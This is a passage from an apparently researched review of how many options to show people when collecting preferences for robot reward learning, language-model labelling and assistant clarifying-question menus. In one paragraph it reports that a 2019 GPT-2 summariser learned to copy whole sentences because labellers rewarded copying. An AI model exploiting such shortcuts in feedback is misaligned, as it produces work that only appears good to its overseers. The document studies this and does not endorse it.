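| 100 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 (a single list) | 78% | 99% |

Across a wider set of tasks, the robot succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 62% with SeqRank, an earlier method that builds much shorter rankings from pairwise questions. It is therefore possible to get the benefits of a ranking without showing more options on the screen at once.

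The method assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It derives most of its pairs this way, so one wrong answer can produce several wrong pairs. Suppose the list has seven clips and the new one is better than all of them. If the person wrongly ranks it below the middle clip, the system will place it below four worse clips, producing four wrong pairs. People are least likely to make such an obvious mistake. If the new clip is only slightly better than the middle one, a mistake is more likely but reverses only that pair.

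The simulations partly support this. On the lever task, learning from lists with 30% of the answers reversed still did better than learning from separate pairs with no errors. Choi and colleagues also report that the method worked with feedback from real people.

Pairwise questions show people the same items repeatedly, and how much this matters depends on the material. Placing 47 clips with 100 questions means showing 200 clips, so a person sees each one about four times. That may be fine for a video of a few seconds. With long answers, a labeller would read far less if all the drafts were on the screen together, unless they remembered the drafts from earlier questions. The card-bet tournament had a similar drawback.

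Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow the Swiss system from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. Their best method pairs items according to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one item wins. This value is highest when both items seem equally likely to win. In a simulation with 100 items, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce better estimates.

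But a predicted 50–50 split can mean two things. The system may have too little information about the items, in which case the question is useful, or the items may be equally good, in which case the person can't answer reliably. The information-gain rule distinguishes these cases by subtracting the person's own uncertainty, but p(1 − p) doesn't distinguish them. Once the scores are accurate, Swiss pairing will mostly match items that are nearly tied. Comparing them might tire a real person, though it didn't tire the simulated one.

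### Varying only the set size

None of these user studies changed K alone, and other recent work usually fixes it too. In *CRED* (2026), people always compared two robot movements. In a study reported in *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people always saw three, a number chosen "to minimize cognitive load" and fit the limits of working memory. That is a reasonable guess, but the study compared ways of choosing the three movements and did not test other set sizes.

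Even three options may strain people's memory. In a pilot for *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants asked for a way to refer back to movements they had already seen, and the researchers added a box for this. Comparing videos is harder than comparing still images or short texts because people can't look at two moments side by side, so the best set size may be smaller for videos.

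A clean test would assign people a goal and randomly vary whether they see two, three, five or nine options, drawn from the same pool at every size. Researchers could then estimate β for each K and record time and workload. Research on teaching robots seems to lack such a test.

In the closest experiment, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*) used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, instead of people to judge pictures of a simulated robot arm. The model compared two pictures or ranked three, four or five, and answered the same number of queries in each case. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded. Where there are two figures, the first comes from training on whole rankings and the second from splitting the rankings into pairs.

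| Pictures per query | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 47% for split pairs, 54% for whole rankings | 26% / 7% |

No set size was best for every task. With only five training runs per method, some averages have standard errors of around 20 percentage points, so even large differences could be due to chance.

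The lack of a clear gain is surprising. By the earlier Fisher calculation, ranking five nearly equal pictures at a constant β should give as much information as 5.4 pairwise comparisons. The model may have ranked larger sets less accurately, or the robot may not have needed the extra information. With training on whole rankings, average success at opening the drawer fell from 74% to 49% when Katkuri and colleagues cut the number of three-picture rankings to a quarter, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. But success varied from 0% to 85% across runs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model ranked larger sets less accurately.

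## Records from the labelling of language-model answers

Companies that train language models have collected far more human choices than robotics researchers have, using sets of two, four and up to nine answers. Some have published how often their labellers agreed. These records come from real labelling work, but the companies were not trying to study set size, so comparisons between their projects are rough.

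### Picking the best of four, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices. Hired labellers read the start of a story and picked the best of four continuations, or read an article or a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. Ziegler and colleagues showed four options so that the time spent reading each prompt was spread over more options.

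This argument was stronger for the summaries. A story excerpt had 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and a continuation about 24, while an article could have 500 and a summary at most 75. The earlier reading-time calculation, which assumes people make no errors, gives a best set size of about four for the continuations and about seven for summaries of the longest articles.

To check the labels, two of the researchers answered 100 queries that five labellers had also answered. The two researchers picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement involving the hired labellers was much lower, but the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text gives the agreement between researchers and labellers as 38% for story continuations and 46% for summaries. An appendix table gives those figures as the agreement among labellers, and gives the agreement between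 researchers and labellers as 44% and 38%. The table is probably right, since it lists each type of agreement separately.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the labellers wanted to work fast and could also take a shortcut by selecting any summary that copied sentences from the source. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. A labeller who took this shortcut could stop at the first copied summary, much as Caplin and colleagues' students stopped at a good-enough sum. But the shortcut works with two summaries as well, so it isn't evidence that four were too many.

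### Pairs and closer supervision, 2020

A year later, many of the same researchers returned to summarising Reddit posts and showed labellers two summaries instead of four. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues describe two changes they made to get better data. They sent labellers large batches between rounds of training, whereas the earlier project had needed labels within about 30 minutes. They also supervised labellers closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. They did not list the switch to pairs among these changes.

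The labelling procedure also changed in ways that made rushing harder. According to the appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, and dismissed the worst performers.

On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

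### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement rates for pairs and sets of four are hard to compare, because the rate expected by chance is 1/K. If a is the agreement rate, a simple correction is

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

The chance-corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The 60% agreement on sets of four becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47, and the 73% on pairs becomes (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46, so the gap of 13 percentage points almost disappears.

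The table applies the correction to all three early OpenAI projects, including InstructGPT. For Ziegler and colleagues, it uses the figures from their appendix.

| Project and task | Who agreed | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four continuations | Two researchers | 62% | 0.49 |
| | Two labellers | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Researcher and labeller | 44% | 0.25 |
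| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Researcher and labeller | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Two labellers | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, rankings of four to nine answers | Two labellers from the training team | 72.6% | 0.45 |
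| | Two labellers from outside it | 77.3% | 0.55 |

Ouyang and colleagues compare their rates with the 73% for pairs of summaries, so their figures presumably count pairs within the rankings. The corrected figures in the table are based on that assumption.

Equal corrected figures don't quite mean equal consistency. Suppose each person's impression of a summary is its shared quality plus a personal error, both normally distributed, and the errors are as large with four summaries as with two. People who agree on 73% of pairs should then agree on about 55% of sets of four, which gives a corrected figure of 0.40 instead of 0.46. By this standard, the researchers did slightly better with four options than with two, but the rates have margins of error of four or five percentage points, which could easily account for the difference.

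### Why these figures can't isolate set size

The researchers were about equally consistent with both set sizes, while the hired labellers improved greatly between the two projects. If four options had been too many for anyone to judge well, the researchers should have improved too. Better supervision and more careful selection of labellers are therefore more likely explanations than the switch to pairs. But four summaries may have been too many only for hurried contractors, in which case smaller sets did help the people who supplied most of the data.

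How hard the summaries are to compare matters at least as much as the number of options. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when they compared two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when a person had written one of them. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.30 and 0.60. Every query had two options, so the number of options can't explain the difference. After the researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

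Measured agreement also depends on how it is counted. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which removes many of the hardest cases. Two analyses of the HelpSteer2 dataset give different weighted kappas, 0.389 in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) and 0.489 in the paper by Wang and colleagues. *Diverging Preferences* also reports 0.268 for another set of pairs, MultiPref. These kappas also depend on strength of preference, so they don't belong in the table above.

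### Rankings of four to nine answers, 2022

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues returned to larger sets and asked for complete rankings. Labellers first opened each answer separately, rated its overall quality from one to seven, and recorded whether it had problems such as made-up facts or harmful advice. They then ranked the answers on a second page, where they could give similar answers the same rank. Rating each answer first probably made the rankings more careful, because a labeller couldn't easily skip the last answer. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people would agree if they saw nine unfamiliar answers and had to rank them immediately.

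The pairs from a ranking depend on each other, partly because a ranking can't contain contradictions. If a labeller ranks B above D and D above A, B must also be above A, so the third pair adds no information. Separate judgements of the six pairs among four answers have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of them form a ranking. For nine answers, the 36 judgements have about 69 billion possible outcomes, and 362,880 of them form a ranking.

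A single misjudgement also affects several pairs. If a labeller overlooks a false statement and ranks the worst of nine answers first, the software records eight wrong pairs. Eight separate comparisons would have given the labeller eight chances to notice the statement.

Shuffling the pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit because each answer in a ranking of K answers could contribute to K − 1 separate updates in one pass through the data, or eight updates in a ranking of nine. Keeping each ranking's pairs together also saved computation, because the model needed to score each answer only once instead of once per pair. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties from the training data.

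Scaling results from the 2020 project suggest how much the extra information in a ranking might improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If a ranking of four is worth 3.8 comparisons, replacing every pair with such a ranking should add about two points. Rankings of nine, worth about 12 comparisons, should add about four. These estimates are optimistic because the added comparisons in the scaling results would also have covered new posts, while those in a ranking all share one post. The estimates also leave out the additional reading and come from models much smaller than today's.

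### A second opinion instead of a larger set

A developer could also spend the extra labelling time on asking more people about the same pair. In the 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues, using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. After correction for chance, agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.54, a larger gain than any effect of set size seen in these records. The team still collected only one label for most pairs so they could cover more of them.

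They also found that discarding low-confidence labels usually made the reward model worse, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does discard doubtful labels from its test set, keeping only the choices marked "much better", because people often changed their minds about answers they had called only slightly better. The two approaches are compatible because a reward model can average out noise over thousands of examples, while noise in a test set can hide the difference between two good models.

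### Current datasets

Developers still differ in how many responses they ask annotators to compare. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, released in 2025, uses pairs. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair and explain their choice in one or two sentences. Meta asked people to pick the best of four responses for its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* as the largest open multilingual dataset of its kind.

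OpenAI has used rankings to study how people's values differ. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. In a follow-up, they had 982 people rank three answers, to compare an original with two rewritten versions. They then split the rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues had done for training, to test how well a scoring method predicted people's preferences.

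Zhang and colleagues say that preference datasets typically show people at most four answers, which makes InstructGPT's sets of up to nine unusual by current standards. However, the public record is incomplete. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that as of 2026 no openly available model came with both its full human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. Many new projects avoid the cost of human labelling by using an AI model to judge the answers.

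### Why four answers can be as narrow as two

The recent projects with four answers used larger sets for a different reason than Ziegler and colleagues did. These projects were designed to find out how people disagree, which is impossible if all the answers express the same values. Someone who asks for help with grief may want a religious answer, but a choice between four secular ones can't reveal that.

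Zhang and colleagues used 21 language models to generate sets of four answers to everyday questions, sampling each answer independently. Averaged over the models, only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion, and only 30% contained one with survival values, which put economic and physical security first. When they prompted a model to generate four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

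Adding more independent answers would be a very inefficient way to get the same variety. If 15% of sets of four contain a traditional answer, each answer has about a 4% chance of being one, and a developer would need about 23 answers for a 60% chance of getting at least one. The true number is probably higher, because models rarely give traditional answers to some questions, however many answers they write. For survival values, about nine answers would match the set of four.

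The difference also affected training. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour particular values, keeping the prompts the same but varying how the answers were written. Models trained on independently written answers beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge made all the choices, so the experiment shows that varied answers can help a model learn, but not whether people find them easier to compare. Distinct answers could reduce careless mistakes, or they could make people weigh different strengths against each other, which is harder.

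In August 2025, OpenAI described a similar method, in which it generated three answers to reflect different realistic opinions and added a fourth from its GPT-4o model. High disagreement in such a dataset is therefore partly a result of its design. If people agreed less on these sets than on pairs from a single model, that would not show that four answers had confused them.

### Long answers and labelling time

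*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) provides rare timing data for difficult questions with long answers. Annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two answers. This is roughly 100 times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took to compare two video clips.

Suppose labellers spend one of those seven minutes on the question and three on each answer. Ranking four answers would then take 13 minutes and ranking nine would take 28, even if sorting them took no extra time. By the Fisher calculation, ranking four would still be more efficient than comparing pairs if labellers kept at least 70% of their pairwise β. The threshold for nine answers would be 57%, but labellers would have read the first answer almost half an hour before finishing the last. They would probably not remember it well enough to rank it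 without rereading.

The same experiment tested a quicker way to learn more from annotators, by having them also mark the passages they liked and disliked. This added only 36 seconds, bringing the task to 455 seconds. Reading another answer would have added three minutes, five times as long. Most of the effort had apparently gone into reading and thinking about the answers, and the annotators already had reasons for their choice.

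Software created another training pair for every passage that an annotator disliked, so each marked-up comparison produced about 10 pairs instead of one, and the time per pair fell by a factor of more than nine. The gain in human evidence was smaller, since the annotator compared only the two original answers. But the additional marks took little time, which is a good reason to ask more about two long answers before adding a third.

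Other recent projects also collect more than people's choices. In Community Alignment, people explained 44% of their choices in their own words. In *CoVal*, people rated criteria for a good answer after finishing each ranking, and could add their own. These explanations and ratings can show whether someone rejected an answer for its tone or its facts, which a longer ranking can't. Neither project reports how much time the additional questions took.

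### Ranking texts by comparing pairs

Some projects get a ranking without asking people to judge a whole list at once. In *RLPO* (2026), three people ranked lists of product reviews through repeated pairwise comparisons, a procedure chosen to reduce cognitive load. The procedure resembles bubble sort, which compares neighbouring items and swaps any that are in the wrong order. A list of ten reviews needs nine comparisons if it is already in order, but up to 45 if it isn't. Binary search, which Choi and colleagues used for video clips, would need at most 25.

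The resulting rankings closely matched reference rankings made by an AI model, scoring between 0.955 and 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the score gives little weight to mistakes near the bottom of a list, where a tired person would probably be least careful. The people did not also rank the reviews directly, so the result doesn't show that comparing pairs made them more accurate.

Rankings can cause problems even when every labeller is careful. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists ties, inconsistent rankings by AI judges, and Condorcet cycles as challenges of learning from rankings. A Condorcet cycle is a contradiction in a group's majority preferences. Suppose three labellers rank three answers, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No order satisfies every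 majority, although each labeller was consistent. Asking about separate pairs would produce the same cycle, but a developer might mistake it for carelessness by the labellers.

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) sets up a simulation that includes both pairs and rankings of small groups of texts. In its model of human error, the chance of judging a pair correctly depends on how different the two texts are:

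$$P(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1 - e^{-\Delta/\tau}\right)$$

Here Δ is the difference between the texts' true scores, τ controls how quickly accuracy rises with that difference, and p_max is 0.99, so even an obvious choice goes wrong 1% of the time. The formula has no term for the number of texts on the screen, so such a simulation can compare how efficiently different designs use noisy answers, but it can't show whether people make more errors when they rank a group.

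None of the labelling projects above had the same annotators judge the same answers both in pairs and in longer rankings. Their agreement rates are consistent with people being as reliable on sets of four as on pairs, but differences in training and difficulty could also be hiding a moderate decline.

### Choices inside products

Products collect preferences from people who are using them for something else. Lambert reports that companies widely use side-by-side choices, and gives the example of an earlier version of ChatGPT that showed a user two answers and asked which was better. Some interfaces show one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the user doesn't have to compare answers.

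The original argument for four options is weaker when users compare answers to questions they have just typed. They don't need to read the prompt, so there is almost no prompt-reading time to spread over more answers. A second answer already doubles the reading, and users aren't paid for it. The two ChatGPT answers in Lambert's example were also very similar in content. A user who can't see much difference may pick one at random to get back to work.

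Image generators such as Midjourney show several images for every request, and Lambert reports that companies like Midjourney use people's selections to train their models. People can take in several images much faster than several long answers. They also have their own reason to compare the images, since they want to find one they can use, whereas a chatbot user usually needs only one good answer and has to do extra work to compare it with another.

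## Clarifying questions whose menu may lack the wanted answer

Many AI assistants ask clarifying questions before they start a task, such as whether a hotel should be near the beach or the station. Options this short take seconds to read, so comparing them takes much less work than comparing drafts. The greater danger is that the menu leaves out the answer the person wants.

### Open and closed survey questions

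Survey researchers have studied this problem with split-sample experiments, in which they randomly assign people to a closed or open version of the same question. The closed version offers a list of answers, while the open version lets people answer in their own words.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked people which issue mattered most in deciding their vote. The closed version listed five issues in random order but also let people name a different one.

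| Answer | Closed question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An issue that was not on the list | 8% | 43% |

Roughly four in five of the people who would have named an unlisted issue seem to have picked a listed one instead. Some may have settled for the closest match. Others may have realised, when they heard the economy mentioned, that it had mattered more to them, in which case the closed question produced the better answer. The percentages are consistent with either explanation.

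Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found an even larger gap when they asked what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. According to *other problems with polls*, a page from a psychology textbook, 61.5% of people endorsed "to think for themselves" when it was on the list, but only 4.6% mentioned it when they had to give their own answers. Many of those who chose it from the list probably did value independent thinking, but may have taken it for granted until the list reminded them of it. An open question can therefore miss what people want too, although Geer (1991) found in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* that on balance people's open answers do reflect their important concerns.

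Closed questions are easier to answer than open ones. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes that people skip them less often, whether online or by phone. For most closed questions, Pew recommends at most four or five choices because people struggle to keep more in mind. But its standard religion question has more than 12, and most people answer it without trouble because they already know their religion and only have to find it on the list.

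### Clarification panes in search engines

Bing has shown some users a clarification pane with a question, such as "What version of Windows are you looking for?", and two to five answers to click. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied 74.6 million displays of these panes. *MIMICS* (2020), a public dataset from the same feature, includes quality ratings by trained annotators. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, analysed those ratings and a later dataset, MIMICS-Duo.

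| Answers in the pane | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate relative to the average (Zamani and colleagues) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Quality of the set of answers, from 0 to 2 (*MIMICS*) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| Panes rated "good" in MIMICS-Duo (Rahmani and colleagues) | 65% | 75% | 84% | 85% |

The number of answers had little effect on clicks, but longer lists received higher ratings. In MIMICS-Duo, nearly all the improvement in ratings came from going from two answers to four.

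Rahmani and colleagues also report that panes with two answers did worst in the older dataset. But the annotators there rated each question before they saw its answers, so the number of answers can't have influenced their ratings. Bing probably generated better questions for the topics that got three answers. A similar problem could affect the whole table, because Bing didn't assign the number of answers at random. A search with five obvious meanings may differ in other ways from a search with two.

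A longer list should suit more people and get more clicks, so the flat click rate could hide some choice overload. But Bing sorts the answers by popularity and relevance, so the last ones may suit hardly anyone. In the Windows example, "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions.

Even five answers often missed a possible meaning of a search. Annotators who judged the answer panes for 2,000 searches rated only 6.4% "good" overall and 86.5% "fair", mostly because they could think of a meaning that the pane didn't cover. In 7.3% of interactions, users clicked more than one answer, so a menu that accepts only one choice would sometimes be inadequate even if it listed every answer.

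A Bing user who finds no suitable option can ignore the pane and read the search results below it. If an assistant waits for an answer before starting work, the user can't skip the question unless the designer has added a way to do so.

### Menus in assistants and coding agents

Makers of AI agents keep these menus short. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build apps with Claude limits clarifying questions to four at a time, with two to four options each. It warns that the options won't always cover what users want, and explains how to add an "Other" choice with a text box. Whether users can type their own answer depends on the developer.

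Other tools handle this differently:

- Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool* also allows up to four questions, each of which can be multiple choice, free text or yes/no.
- Rao, in *Feat*, a January 2026 code change for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, allows up to three questions with two or three choices each, and includes "Other" only when the agent wants free text. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, adds a "None of the above" row of its own.
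- LangChain's *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION* makes "Other" available in every menu.
- OpenClaw's *Ask user* lets people reply with a number, an option's label or their own answer.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such menus affect what people do next. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions with two options each, such as whether they would install the lock themselves or have someone do it, and the assistant's plan followed their choices. The other half got a plan straight away, with these details chosen at random. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke one of the stated requirements, such as installation within a week.

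| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a plan with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They accepted both correct and faulty plans more often than people who weren't asked questions, but were about as good at telling them apart. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty plans was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. Some of the extra acceptance makes sense, because their plans matched their preferences. It is harder to justify why they accepted errors more often in parts of the plan they had been asked about (60%) than in other parts (43%).

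This result is worrying when a menu lacks the wanted answer. A user who picks their second choice will get a plan that matches their reply, and may check it less carefully because they feel understood. Zheng and colleagues did not test this case, but their results suggest that a developer shouldn't treat user satisfaction as proof that the menu was complete.

They also did not compare menus with open questions. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for selecting the questions whose answers would change the code an agent writes, but leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work. The surveys therefore remain the best evidence that menus save effort and that open questions recover answers a menu leaves out. Geer notes that survey researchers avoided open questions because the answers were difficult and expensive to code and analyse. That objection is weaker now that a language model can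 read a typed reply immediately.

### Choice set misspecification

An incomplete menu does more harm if the system treats it as complete. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a system is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

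The mistake enters through the denominator of the logit choice model. If θ stands for one possible set of preferences, c for the person's choice and C for the options the system thinks they had, then

$$P(\theta \mid c, C) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}\, P(\theta)$$

Suppose C includes an attractive option that the person never had. The denominator is then too large for all the preferences that favour this option. The system wrongly lowers the probability of those preferences because it assumes that someone who held them would have chosen the option.

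The hotel question shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of an assistant's users love beaches, and the other half want a quiet suburb, with the beach as their second choice. The menu offers only the beach and the station, so 95% of each group picks the beach. When a user picks the beach, the assistant should therefore still assign a 50% probability to the user being in either group.

Suppose the assistant treats the answer as a choice from every area of town. It expects beach lovers to pick the beach 95% of the time and people who want quiet to pick it 5% of the time, so it becomes 95% sure the user loves beaches. A second question with the same gap would make it 99.7% sure. More questions make the error worse because the assistant counts each forced choice as new evidence.

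Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with a robot that learned by watching a person choose routes across a grid with patches of lava. They measured how much less reward, on average, the robot earned when it was wrong about the person's options than when it knew them.

| The robot's mistake | Where the best option was | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left out options the person had | In both sets | 0.04 |
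| Added options the person lacked | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Did both | In both sets | 0.00 |
| Added options the person lacked | Only in the robot's set | 0.23 |
| Did both | Only in the robot's set | 2.06 |

The robot's mistakes about the person's options did little harm on average as long as the person could choose the best one. Losses were larger when the person couldn't choose the best option but the robot assumed they could, as happens when a user's menu lacks the wanted answer. In the last row, the person's choice could be the worst of the options the robot considered, and the robot then learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The largest loss was 24.7.

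These mistakes can cause underconfidence as well as overconfidence. In the fourth row, which is closest to the hotel example, the robot was usually less certain than it should have been. The direction of the error depends on which options the system adds and which preferences it considers possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure of a person's options should assume a large set, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. A system that shows a menu doesn't have to guess, because it can record which options were on the screen. But it loses that information if it saves only "wants a beach hotel" and discards the question. Anthropic's example program avoids this by returning the original questions and their options to Claude along with the answers. Even a complete record, though, can't show whether the person read every option.

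### Ways to answer outside the menu

A "none of these" option lets users report with one click that the menu lacks the answer they want. NVIDIA's labelling has a similar option, "neither response is valid".

People may not use a "none of these" option. In the election poll, only 8% of people given a list chose an answer outside it, while 43% of those asked without a list gave an answer that wasn't on it. The interviewers accepted other answers but didn't offer "other" as a choice, so a visible button might do better. Still, adding "other" to a list probably doesn't make it work like an open question. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses an automatic check that counts any question with an "other" option as open-ended. This correctly describes which answers are possible, but it may not describe how people behave. A "none of these" button can also attract people who don't want to think, like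 the seven-point default in the overload experiment by Dean and colleagues.

Free text recovers more because people can say what the menu left out. It also takes more effort, so it works best as an addition to the menu for the people who need it. But a text box below a menu doesn't get the same answers as an open question asked on its own. Pew Research Center reports that people who have just answered closed questions are much more likely to mention the same ideas in a related open question. To find out what a menu lacks, a developer should therefore ask some users the open question before showing them the menu. Survey researchers do this in pilot studies and use the most common answers to write the response options.

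The third remedy, a follow-up menu, can cover many more answers with little reading, as in Mandler's question trees. Two rounds of four options can distinguish 16 answers, but both menus have to contain a suitable option. If each does so 90% of the time, the person reaches the right answer only 81% of the time.

A follow-up question can reveal a preference that the first menu missed if it asks why the user chose an option. Suppose a user who wants quiet picks the beach. Asking which beach they prefer would not reveal that they want quiet, but asking what they like about the beach and offering "quiet", "swimming" and "the view" could. The assistant could then suggest the suburb.

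A follow-up menu helps only if people are willing to reject a first menu that doesn't suit them. Suppose the first menu suits 57% of people, and a second would suit the same share of the rest. If everyone the first menu didn't suit clicked "none of these", the two menus together would suit about 82%. If only 8% of people clicked it, as in the election poll, the second menu would add less than five percentage points.

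The timing of follow-up questions also matters, at least for coding agents. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked a client all their questions before coding with agents that could keep asking as they worked. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when the questions came first and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the counts were 29 and three. This may be because new answers kept changing the requirements, and the agents confused outdated assumptions with current ones.
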